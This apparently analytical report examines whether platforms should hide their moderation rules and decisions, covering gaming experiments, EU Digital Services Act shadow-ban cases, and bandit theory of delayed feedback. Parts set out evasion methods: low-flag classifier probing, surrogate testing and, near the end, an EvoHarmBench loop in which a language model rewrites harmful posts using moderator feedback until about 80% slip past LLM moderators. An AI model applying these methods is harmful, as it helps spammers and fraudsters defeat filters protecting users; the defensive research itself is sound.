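To test the theory on real data, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another, and simulated applicants who guess the rule from other people's results. When each applicant had seen few results, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points, and the hidden rule wrongly rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants. Even with 4,096 results per applicant, it was still about 4 points. In one case based on Prosper's social network, an applicant would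 have got a loan with her true details, but she changed them because nearly all her contacts had been unsuccessful, and the rule rejected her.

An opaque rule therefore favours people who have seen many of its decisions. On a social network, these are the spammers, who may run thousands of probes, while an honest user may see one decision in ten years. The simulation doesn't model this situation directly, since its applicants don't send probes. It also assumes that the bank can't predict how applicants will guess. If the bank could predict their guesses, it could adjust its rule to their mistakes.

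### Paying Kenyans to game an algorithm

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) compared hidden and disclosed rules in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how participants used their phones, but not the content of their calls or messages. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan. Each week the app offered a challenge, such as earning up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified the participant as having a high income.

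The researchers first paid people to do more of each behaviour, to measure how easily they could fake it. For each US cent offered per text message, participants sent about 24 more texts a week, but for each cent offered per person called during working hours, they called only about 0.5 more people. The ordinary rule gave weight to whatever best predicted income before anyone had a reason to cheat. The researchers' "strategy-robust" rule gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to fake.

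They then randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules, and either showed them the exact formula or told them only the goal and the reward. The table shows the typical error in dollars for three targets combined (income, intelligence test score and overall phone activity). The average payout was about $3.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

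Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule did only 8% worse than the hidden ordinary one, and Björkegren and colleagues give this 8% as the most performance a platform would lose through transparency. But a platform can also hide a robust rule, which gave the lowest error in the experiment. The disclosed robust rule did 13% worse than the hidden robust one.

Hiding the rule helped here but did harm in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, probably because a person with a high income didn't need to change anything for the app to guess correctly, unlike the applicants who had to reach 60. Participants who didn't know the formula also guessed badly at what it rewarded. Those trying to look rich placed fewer calls and sent more texts on average, but the formula rewarded the opposite. These changes were small enough to be due to chance.

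Each group contributed between 216 and 252 weeks of data, but each challenge lasted only a week, so the experiment shows what hiding a rule achieves before people have had much time to study it. A spammer who tests a filter every day would learn more about its rule. A platform that relies on behaviour that is hard to fake is harmed less when its rule leaks, as Facebook found when it began to use the source addresses of phishing messages. Such a platform can tell honest users more.

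### Reviews that stayed up for weeks

Delay may protect a detection method, as it seems to have done on Instagram, but honest users are exposed to the abuse in the meantime. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) measured a delay on Amazon. Sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, averaging about 16,000 members each, and refunded the price of the product once a five-star review appeared. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the researchers identified about 1,500 products whose sellers did this and checked the products' reviews on Amazon.

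Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for products the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers. The deleted reviews stayed up for a median of 53 days and an average of over 100, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. Most sellers had therefore finished recruiting weeks before Amazon deleted the typical review.

By then the reviews had already raised the products' average weekly rating from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, though it began to fall back after about two weeks. Weekly sales rose from around 16 to roughly 20, and the products still ranked higher in Amazon's search two months after recruiting ended. The reviews also hurt buyers. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after the sellers stopped recruiting, and rose most for new products and those with few reviews.

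Amazon may have just been slow, since nothing suggests that it waited on purpose. But a deliberate wait of the same length would have harmed buyers just as much. It would also have appeared to slow adaptation, because a seller who has already made the money has little reason to change methods.

### Can a secret penalty deter anyone?

Deterrence works by making people expect a penalty for breaking a rule, so a penalty that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. This fits the Facebook comment study, in which deleting comments reduced rule-breaking even among other people, but hiding them had little effect.

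Visible explanations can also reach people who have done nothing wrong. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two large Reddit communities over 13 months. People who saw a moderator explain the removal of someone else's post later posted and interacted more than similar users who had not. This shows that bystanders notice explanations, but not that they break fewer rules as a result.

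A hidden penalty can still discourage abuse by making it unprofitable. Sherry He and colleagues did not see Amazon ban sellers for buying reviews or demote their products in search results, and they suggest that demotion could cause sellers to lose money on fake reviews. Sellers would see that their sales hadn't risen even without a notice. But each new seller would have to lose money to learn that the reviews don't work, and some might blame a bad product or try a different supplier of reviews.

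A platform can deter some abuse without revealing individual decisions by announcing its policy in general terms, as Google did with bought links. Buyers then have reason to doubt every link they buy. The same method harms honest users more when the penalty applies to people's posts, because anyone whose audience shrinks may suspect a secret ban and has no way to rule it out.

### What Article 17 requires

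Platforms in the European Union can no longer freely withhold the reasons for their moderation decisions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, hosting services (those that store what their users post) must give a user "clear and specific" reasons when they remove or demote a post, stop payments, or suspend the service or the account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms.

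The statement must include the type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies. It must also give the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term that the content broke, and the ways to contest the decision. It must be as precise as reasonably possible and let the user appeal effectively. Article 17 doesn't mention classifier weights or thresholds, so a platform can probably name the post and the rule without publishing its filter.

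Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 17's paragraph on timing. The duty to explain a restriction applies only if the platform has the user's electronic contact details, and it applies "at the latest from the date that the restriction is imposed", regardless of when the platform detected the abuse. A platform that detects a fake account, waits three weeks, then bans it and explains why appears to comply. One that hides the account's posts at once and tells the owner three weeks later does not. For abuse that the law doesn't exempt, Article 17 therefore allows platforms to delay enforcement but not to hide it, even though delay exposes users for longer and hidden enforcement can protect them immediately.

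The main exemption is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers ordinary spam. According to the law's preamble, this means content that someone spreads by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Content must be deceptive, high-volume and commercial to qualify. A network of political bots may not be commercial, and a swindler who writes to a few people by hand doesn't produce a high volume.

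The exemption also depends on what the content actually is, not on how the platform's classifier labeled it. Suppose a platform silently hides 1,000 accounts as spam and 90 of them are honest. The exemption covers at most the other 910. The platform owes the 90 honest users an explanation, but it doesn't know who they are, and notifying all 1,000 accounts would also alert the spammers.

Under the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards that advocacy groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, companies should notify every user they act against. Companies may make exceptions, for instance for spam, phishing or malware, if they set them out clearly in their rules, so users at least learn that a company may act without telling them. This is broader than the EU's exemption because it covers phishing and malware even when these are not commercial.

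### An account that vanished from search

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, brought what appears to be the first court case about shadow bans under Article 17. On 11 October 2023, he used his paid premium account on X to criticise an EU proposal to scan private chats for images of child abuse. X's automated system linked the post to child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. It stopped suggesting his name, left his posts out of search results and stopped showing them to non-followers.

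Mekić found out about the restriction two days later from other users. He wrote to X and got a standard reply that did not mention it. X's lawyers explained the cause only on 12 January 2024, after he had sued, and acknowledged that the post had not broken any rule.

On 5 July 2024, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected two arguments from X. X argued that Article 17 covers restrictions on specific information, whereas it had restricted an account. The judge replied that reducing the visibility of everything a person posts also reduces the visibility of each post. X also argued that explaining every decision would be disproportionate, given how many posts it handles. The judge disagreed because the law places extra duties on large platforms and X had not shown why it couldn't meet them.

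The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but did not issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had shown no harm from the breach. Mekić won $1.87 for the days when he had paid for a service he didn't fully receive. The judge also ordered X to give him a working point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, concedes that explanations could in theory help spammers get around moderation. But he notes that Article 17 has only narrow exceptions and no general test of proportionality, so the judge could not create one for X. He considers excessive transparency a remote danger because platforms comply so poorly with the duty to explain. He suggests that judges might read the spam exemption more broadly if compliance improved.

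Techdirt, a technology policy blog, argues that Article 17 has effectively outlawed shadow bans, which sites relied on for years against trolls. This is largely right about the law, since a troll who posts insults for fun isn't sending commercial content. It is less clear how much sites have lost, because there is little evidence that shadow bans keep anyone from coming back. The law still allows secrecy against commercial spam, where the case for it is strongest.

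### Decisions since then

Mekić also used the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets people request the data a company holds about them. X gave him notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the matter after reading the unredacted notes.

According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court required X to disclose the labels that its spam filter had attached to Mekić's account, because there were few of them, some were out of date, and X had not shown a plausible, concrete risk. The same applied to labels marking content as unsuitable for work. The court allowed X to withhold the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions. It reasoned that bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X's systems respond, and that the day of each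 action was enough for Mekić.

The exception for times makes sense given how spammers adapt. If X usually acted 40 minutes after a post appeared, for example, a spammer who knew this could plan campaigns that last 35 minutes. The labels carry more information than the times about what X looks for, but a few old labels from a single account reveal little about the current filter. The court considered only one person's request. An operator who made the same request for hundreds of accounts could compare the labels, but would have to ask for personal data in the names of fake people.

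According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), X faces a penalty of €4,000 for each day it doesn't comply, and Mekić had received only about 10% of his data. Three days after the ruling, Kathmann and Dassen, two members of the Dutch parliament, asked the government for its response (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026).

A Belgian court had reached a similar result by different reasoning on 3 June 2024, when the Ghent Court of Appeal ruled that Meta had unlawfully reduced the reach of a politician's Facebook page in 2021. Stolle (2024) explains in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* that the court objected because software had made the decision without human involvement and the politician could not contest it. The restriction also did not apply to his paid advertising, so Meta continued to earn money from him.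 Leerssen puts the damages at €27,279.

The politician lost on one point, which shows how hard a hidden penalty is to prove. He claimed that the ban had continued after 2021, because his posts still reached far fewer people than in 2020. Meta answered that reach depends on many factors and that it had reduced the spread of social content for everyone, and the court believed Meta. Mekić had better evidence, since anyone could type his name into X's search box and see that he was missing. If a platform instead demotes posts slightly in a personalised feed, users have almost no evidence to take to court.

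Regulators can demand internal records that a user can't get. Notebookcheck reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, and the most common was that platforms restricted accounts or content without properly saying why. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several about the duty to give reasons. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body for a small fee under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

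### Letting spammers clean up

YouTube is testing a more open approach, even for spam. Its rules already give a channel a warning or a strike for violations such as inflating viewing figures, and three strikes within 90 days can end the channel. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*, reported on 29 October that some channels facing termination will instead enter a 30-day locked period. YouTube notifies the owner, who can edit or delete the offending videos, delete every video, or appeal. YouTube unlocks the channel if it passes a review and terminates it if the owner does nothing.

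An honest owner gets a chance to repair a mistake that might otherwise make them lose years of work, but a spammer also gets a new way to test videos, by deleting half of them and asking for a review to learn whether the rest are acceptable. This is slow and inefficient, because the owner can't upload or comment while the channel is locked. A spammer can therefore test only old videos, and each channel has to be close to termination first.

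Much depends on how specific YouTube's notices are. If they list the videos that broke the rules, honest owners don't have to guess which ones did, and spammers don't have to run tests to find out. Someone with hundreds of channels could also clean up many of them at once. YouTube could check for this by recording how often unlocked channels break the spam rules again, and whether other channels under the same control change their videos at the same time.

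## What does theory predict when generative models make each attempt cheap?

A spammer who used YouTube's reviews to test videos would have to make the videos, risk a channel and wait for each review. Similarly, most attempts to get past a filter require the spammer to write a new version, possibly use up an account or an address, and wait to learn whether it worked. Generative models, which produce text or images on request, remove almost all the work of writing a new version. They don't make the platform respond any sooner, and they probably do much less to make accounts cheaper.

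### Ten rounds of trial

In this invented example, a spammer needs ten rounds of testing to get past a filter and writes each version based on the previous result. The platform either reports each result immediately or delays it by a day.

| Writing time per round | Instant answers | Answers after one day | Total time grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 20 days | 30 days | 1.5 |
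| One minute | 10 minutes | 10 days and 10 minutes | 1,441 |

If each round takes w days to write and d days to answer, n rounds take n(w + d) days, so delay multiplies the total time by 1 + d/w. The delay adds ten days in both rows, but that is less than half the total when a person does the writing and nearly all of it when a model does, so the platform then sets the spammer's pace. If the platform needs an hour to retrain its filter, a spammer using a model and facing no delay could go through all ten rounds six times in that hour.

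Delay also affects how much a platform gains by hiding its reasons. A vague answer leaves the spammer with more things to try, so the spammer needs more rounds. If the number of rounds doubles and answers are instant, a person writing by hand needs 40 days instead of 20. A spammer with a model needs 20 minutes instead of 10, which hardly matters. If each answer takes a day, the same vagueness delays the spammer with the model by another 10 days. Once a model does the writing, vague answers slow a spammer down only if each attempt still takes time or requires something the spammer has to pay for.

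Waiting takes no labour, however. A spammer who runs 100 campaigns can wait for answers about all of them at once, so delay mainly postpones the income from each new campaign. The example also exaggerates how much models have changed bulk spam. Graham-Cumming was generating thousands of versions in 2004, and Stein listed text as easy to change in 2011. Two days of writing per round is more realistic for a convincing scam or a fake news site than for bulk spam.

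### Many versions in one round

The ten days in the example depend on the spammer trying one version per round. A spammer with a generative model can write 1,000 versions as easily as one, send them all and wait only once for the results. In the 1,000-word example, a spammer who already has a message just above the threshold could test every word on the same day.

Statisticians study this situation as a "multi-armed bandit", named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each machine is a version of the message, and each message sent is one play. Regret is the number of successes the spammer misses by not using the best version from the start. In a batched bandit, results arrive only at the end of each batch, as they do for a spammer whose feedback is delayed.

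*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) takes its question from clinical trials, where doctors may wait months to see whether a treatment worked. Its method tries two options equally often in the first batch. If one is clearly better, the method uses it from then on. Otherwise, it keeps comparing them in a larger batch. In the last batch, it uses whichever option has done better so far.

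*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended this to any number of options by dropping the clearly worse ones after each batch. For T messages in M batches, the loss grows roughly as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). The table applies this formula to a million messages. It leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Batches | Waits for an answer | Approximate loss |
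|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,250 |
| One per message | 999,999 | 1,000 |

The spammer has to wait for results after every batch except the last, whose results they don't need. With three batches, they would spread about 2,700 messages evenly over the versions and drop the bad ones. They would continue with the rest until they had sent about 139,000 messages in total, then use the best version for the remaining 861,000.

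The number of batches needed to do nearly as well as with instant answers grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of T. It is about four for a million messages and less than five for a billion. Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better, even one that chooses the size of each batch after seeing the previous results.

In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 trials, Perchet and colleagues found that a method using five batches could beat UCB2, a standard method that used about 50. UCB2 usually lost less in the other tests, but it requires much more waiting for results. In their example of a medical trial where each result takes six months, their method would finish in a year and a half, while UCB2 could take 28 years.

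A one-day delay may therefore slow a spammer by only three days instead of ten, if they can list the candidate versions in advance. If no version on the list works, they have to write and test a new list. The theory also assumes that the spammer eventually sees the result for each message, which requires canary accounts or separate links when the platform hides its decisions.

### When the filter changes during the wait

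So far, each version's chance of passing has stayed the same. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) compares this stable setting with an "adversarial" one, in which results may change in any way, including the way that hurts the learner most.

In a stable setting, an old answer about a version is as useful as a new one. One method stores the answers for each version in a queue. If it needs an answer that hasn't arrived, it keeps sending the same version until one does. The extra loss is at most the number of messages still awaiting answers. Suppose a spammer choosing between two versions would lose 1,000 of a million messages with instant answers. If each answer comes 99 messages late, the loss is at most about 1,100.

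In an adversarial setting, the method instead runs 100 copies of the learner, which take turns so that each has its answer before its next turn. Each copy handles only 10,000 messages. If the loss grows with the square root of the number of messages, each copy loses 100 and the copies together lose 10,000, ten times the loss without delay. Delay therefore multiplies the loss in an adversarial setting, rather than adding to it as in a stable one.

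Joulani and colleagues could prove that no learner does better than this in the adversarial case only if the learner also sees how the unsent versions would have done, which a spammer normally doesn't. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) shows that the best possible loss in the adversarial setting is about √(TK) + √D, where T is the number of messages, K is the number of versions and D is the sum of all the messages' delays. With a million messages, each with a delay of 99 messages, √D is about 10,000. That raises the loss roughly eightfold with two versions, but only by about a tenth with 10,000. A spammer who tests thousands of versions learns slowly even with instant answers, so delay makes less difference.

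The formulas measure delay in messages, not days. If a spammer sends 100,000 messages a day, a one-day delay means 100,000 messages go out before the first answer arrives. In a ten-day campaign of a million messages, √D is about 316,000, nearly a third of the total. The spammer can reduce √D by sending fewer messages at first, but the campaign then takes longer.

Batches also help much less when the filter can change. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019) prove that in this adversarial setting, a spammer who sends T messages in B batches can lose at least on the order of T/B of them. With three batches, the spammer could therefore lose about 333,000 of a million messages, compared with 2,700 when the filter is stable. A spammer with 100 versions would need at least 100 batches to do as well as with instant answers, and about 10,000 if they had to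 fix the batch sizes in advance.

These figures describe the worst case, and they measure how far the learner falls short of the single version that would have done best over the whole campaign. If the filter changes so often that no version works for long, even that version would do badly, so the learner could nearly match it and still get little spam through.

Real filters usually change only when they are updated, so a delay is most useful if the platform retrains before the spammer can use what they have learned. Suppose the platform retrains once a week, every update makes the winning version useless, and the spammer needs three batches and therefore two waits. With a one-day delay, the spammer can use the winning version for five days out of seven. A three-day delay leaves one day, and a four-day delay leaves none. If the platform retrains every day, a one-day delay is enough to leave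 no time.

Retraining a filter doesn't always make what spammers have learned useless, since they can return to old words, as in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game. But even a partial change to the filter makes the results of a round of tests less useful. Luo (2026) argues similarly in *Whetstones* that malware that adapts to a detector has to start learning again with each new release.

The platform also faces a delay, because it needs to learn which messages were spam before it can retrain. Li, Liang and Tizghadam model both delays in *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay*, for a classifier of network traffic where some senders disguise their traffic to get priority. They prove an upper limit on the classifier's loss that grows as √(1 + 4τ), where τ is the delay of the true labels. At τ = 10, this limit is 6.4 times as high as with instant labels.

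As long as attackers see the classifier late, that limit is the same whether the delay is one round or 100. A longer delay could still help, because the limit is a worst-case guarantee, but the model provides no evidence that it does. In the experiments, the classifier got 91% of cases right even when half the senders reacted to it immediately and labels came ten rounds late.

Secrecy can also lengthen the platform's delay. When the platform hides spam, it loses user reports as well as appeals, so it may get fewer labels for retraining and get them later.

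### Testing without the platform

A spammer can avoid most of the waiting by testing messages on a surrogate model instead of the real filter. The spammer needs at least one round of the filter's verdicts to train the surrogate, but can then test many versions in seconds until the filter changes. A one-day delay in feedback may therefore slow the spammer by only one day in total.

The surrogate needn't be very accurate. Suppose 1% of the versions a model writes would pass the real filter, but 20% of those that pass the surrogate would. The spammer then needs about five live attempts for each success instead of 100. If those five fail, though, the spammer can't tell whether the surrogate was inaccurate from the start or the filter has changed since, and may have to collect another round of answers from the real filter.

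Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*) note that attackers who rely entirely on a surrogate model built from other data can prepare without sending the target classifier anything it could catch. These attacks have limited success because they aren't designed for that particular classifier. Training the surrogate on the target's own decisions makes it more specific, but attackers then have to submit bad content to get examples of what the target blocks.

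Sometimes the attacker can find those examples in public. In *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied fake reviews on Amazon and Yelp. They note that Yelp releases reviews it has identified as spam, and that the websites Fakespot and ReviewMeta published their own verdicts and explained which signals they used. In their simulations, spammers could use such data to plan effective campaigns without knowing the detector's exact settings. A platform gains little by withholding its verdicts if others publish good approximations of them.

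### Sending blind

A spammer who can write versions for almost nothing may not need to learn anything, but guessing at random can still be far too expensive for ordinary spam. In the 1,000-word example, about seven in a million random guesses get through. If a model writes each version for a hundredth of a cent, a million versions cost $100, or about $15 per delivered message.

Most spammers can guess better than this. In tests by Wittel and Wu, adding common English words got most messages past one filter. Suppose writing a version costs w, each blocked message uses up accounts worth a, and each delivered message earns v. Sending without feedback is then profitable if the success rate is above (w + a)/(v + a).

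The table uses invented prices. Each delivered message earns one cent, each version costs a hundredth of a cent to write, and the platform closes an account after ten blocked messages.

| Price of an account | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Free | 1% |
| $0.10 | about 50% |
| $1 | 91% |

If a person wrote each version for 50 cents, blind sending would not be profitable at any success rate. With generative models it can be, depending on the price of accounts. Making the writing free would lower the 50% figure by only half a percentage point.

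Withholding feedback hardly affects a blind sender who is already above the break-even rate. The sender will eventually notice if sales fall, but doesn't need to know which versions failed. Withholding feedback matters more to a sender just below that rate, who could use it to find and reuse the versions that work and so make the campaign profitable. Blind sending also gives the platform a large and varied set of examples to train on, if it can recognise them as spam.

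### Paying only for failures

Query counts treat every attempt as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that an attacker pays mainly for flagged queries, meaning those that the filter labels as bad. They write the cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q stands for the number of queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of being caught. From Facebook's and Twitter's published rules in 2023, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook allowed up to 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

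Research on image classifiers has examined attacks in which the attacker slightly changes a forbidden picture until the classifier lets it through. The existing methods were designed to use few queries, and about half or more of those queries were flagged. Much of the work is finding the filter's boundary by repeated halving, which is quick, but about half the tests land on the side that gets flagged.

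An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by starting from a version that passes and moving towards the forbidden picture in small steps, stopping at the first refusal. If there are 1,000 steps, this takes up to 1,000 queries instead of the ten needed for binary search, but only one is flagged. The method comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time.

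Against a commercial detector of sexual images, an ordinary attack needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. A version that used small steps needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If an account can survive seven violations, the small-step version needs 12 accounts instead of 25. Small steps helped less with another kind of attack, which measures the size of the change to a picture differently. The most cautious versions of that attack made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, that unflagged queries also cost something, and that attackers should balance the two kinds of query.

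### Delay makes caution slow

Searching in small steps is practical only if each answer comes immediately. If answers are delayed, the attacker must either wait for each one or send many attempts together, some of which will be blocked. Suppose again that there are 1,000 steps. The platform silently stops an account from reaching anyone after seven blocked attempts, and the attacker learns each result a day later.

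| Search method | Queries | Blocked, on average | Days of waiting | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | about 500 | 1 | about 500 | 1 |
| Halving the range | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Two batches | 62 | 31 | 2 | at least 5 |
| One batch | 999 | 500 | 1 | at least 72 |

The attacker can therefore avoid the delay by sending attempts in batches, as the bandit results suggest, but this takes more accounts. The account figures are minimums because the attacker doesn't know which attempts the platform will block, and so has to put only a few on each account. Delay and a limit on blocked attempts work better together than either does alone. With instant answers, the attacker finds the boundary in minutes and loses at most one account. If answers are delayed but accounts are free, the attacker can find it in a day with one batch.

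This depends on the platform acting against the account immediately and hiding only the result. If the platform instead lets the account continue until a ban wave, one account can be used for all 999 attempts, and the limit of seven no longer matters. A delayed ban therefore allows an attacker with many versions more attempts per account than hidden enforcement does, so it is poorly suited to spam with thousands of variants.

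### Recognising someone who is probing

Even if the filter flags almost none of a careful search, the pattern of uploads can reveal it, because uploading 1,000 nearly identical pictures is unusual. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two systems that look for attacks in the sequence of a user's queries, one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner and another called Blacklight. Their measure of stealth doesn't account for such defences, so an attack that triggers few flags might still be easy to recognise.

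The argument for this defence is that attackers learn most from a probe that differs from the previous one in a single respect, so they lose some information by making their probes look unrelated. If a generative model rewrites the whole message each time, the attacker doesn't know whether it passed because of the new greeting, the missing link or the different product name. They can still compare averages over many messages, but they learn little about any one change from each result.

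Delay also helps the platform. If it withholds its answers for a day, it can compare all of that day's attempts before the attacker learns anything from them. Attackers who respond by sending larger batches give the platform a larger number of similar probes to compare.

An attacker can weaken this defence by spreading the probes over many accounts. The platform then has to compare attempts across accounts instead of within one, which takes more computing and produces more accidental matches. Honest people also send near-copies. A shop emails the same offer to thousands of customers, changing only the name, and someone whose post the filter blocks may reword it five times. If the platform treats such people as attackers, it is most likely to harm those it has already blocked by mistake.

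An attacker who tests on a surrogate or sends blind also leaves no such sequence to find. Watching for probes therefore works best against attackers who need precise answers from this particular filter, and withholding feedback also hurts those attackers most.

### Behaviour that a model can't rewrite

If spammers can change their wording without effort, a filter has to rely more on things that take effort or money to change, such as the age of an account, the network it uses and how it behaves. Ge and colleagues tested behavioral signals on about 1.2 million Amazon reviews and 247,000 Yelp reviews. These signals ignore the text and include a sudden rise in the number of reviews, a jump in the average rating and an unusual concentration of one rating.

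A spammer can't easily avoid all of these, because fake reviews are only worth posting if they change the rating. If a product has 100 reviews averaging 3 stars, raising the average to 4 takes 100 five-star reviews, which stand out as a block of identical ratings. An equal mix of four-star and five-star reviews looks more natural but takes 200. If the product can gain only ten extra reviews a week without attracting attention, mixing the ratings lengthens the campaign from 10 weeks to 20. Using a model to write all 200 reviews in minutes doesn't reduce the number needed.

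In the researchers' simulations, only nine combinations of signals were profitable to evade, and no spammer could evade many signals at once. But they also found some campaigns that none of the individual signals caught. Retraining a detector on simulated campaigns made it more accurate than any fixed signal. The researchers lacked real examples of evasive reviews and generated their own, so real spammers might behave differently.

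### What to look for

Outsiders can check some of the theory's predictions. Because generative models have reduced the cost of writing messages, campaigns should now contain many differently worded messages from the first day, instead of changing their wording only after a block. Spammers should also spend a larger share of their money on aged, verified or stolen accounts. Filters that depend on wording should need retraining more often, while signals such as the sending network should stay reliable for longer.

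If spam remains as repetitive as it was before generative models, wording probably never limited most spammers. Easier writing would then make little difference to the value of withholding feedback, because those spammers would already have been limited by their accounts, their addresses or the number of people willing to buy.

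## What has happened since spammers began using generative models?

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. By the end of that period, language models were writing at least 51% of the spam but only 14% of the emails used for business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

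### What the 51% counts

Nobody can tell for certain from an email's text whether a model wrote it, so the researchers relied on dates. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a detector that flags an email from the summer of 2022 is almost certainly wrong. The researchers used these mistakes to estimate the false-positive rates of three detectors, which they also tested on emails they had generated with models. The share of emails flagged by each detector rose steadily after ChatGPT's release.

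The 51% comes from the most precise detector and is probably too low. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written emails and misses 10% of model-written ones (these error rates are invented). If it flags 51% of the spam, models wrote about 56% of it.

The figure covers only mail that Barracuda caught, so if model-written spam gets past filters more often, its share of all spam is higher. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* also applies the figure too broadly, to spam and malicious email together, although the share for business email compromise was much lower.

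This share may be lower because these fraudsters choose their targets carefully and send few messages, so wording probably never limited them. The lower share is still a little surprising, because a model should save the most work where each message has to be convincing.

Newer figures measure other things. Digital Watch's *AI-driven scams dominate malicious email campaigns* reports that the Catalan Cybersecurity Agency found AI-made text, video or voice in 82.6% of emails with malicious links, but this figure excludes ordinary advertising spam. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that a third of 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 were malicious or unwanted, but not how many of those were written with AI. The 51% therefore still appears to be the best estimate for spam as a whole, though the share has probably risen since.

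### Many versions, but not necessarily tests

In theory, campaigns should now contain many differently worded messages from the first day. Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers use models to produce several versions of one email. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which summarizes the research, shows two spam emails that seem to be rewordings of each other and compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement to see which does better.

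The variants alone don't show that anyone was testing. A spammer may reword messages because a filter can easily match identical copies. Evidence of testing would be a spammer sending more of the versions that got through and dropping the rest. Researchers can't see this in a collection of caught emails, because it doesn't include the versions that got through.

The model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent. Wei Hao, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies.

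Spammers still use at least one strategy from the early 2000s, the good-word attack, which doesn't require feedback from the filter. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails that used hidden harmless text to get past filters, including AI-based ones. The attackers used language models to scale up these campaigns. The models make the attack easier because they can write any amount of harmless text.

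### Rewriting a post until it passes

Language models can disguise a message in one attempt or over many. In 2024, researchers tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint on phishing emails before and after a model had rephrased them. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) summarizes the result as a substantial drop in accuracy. *PiMRef* (2025) describes an attack in which a model infers a victim's interests from their profile and writes a phishing email to match. Such emails escaped almost all the detectors in the paper's tests. Neither attack needs feedback from the filter, so withholding it would not hinder them.

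Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, tested an attacker who does learn from the answers. They collected 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms, including spam, gambling advertisements and abuse, and sorted them into 229 groups of similar posts. For each group, they ran 12 rounds of the same procedure:

1. A model rewrites every post in the group according to one written strategy, such as replacing words with others that sound alike.
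2. The moderator, another language model, passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A model judges whether readers would still recognise the original meaning.
4. A model reads the verdicts and reasons, works out what went wrong and proposes a new strategy. The attacker adopts it only if it scores better than the old one.

Seven leading models, acting as moderators, missed 38.4% of the original posts on average. After 12 rounds, 80.3% of all rewrites and 78.0% of spam rewrites got past them with their meaning intact. The rewrites' success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

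The starting figure is high partly because every original post had escaped a platform's moderation before a user reported it. Jian and colleagues tested only the text, while a real platform can also consider the account and its network.

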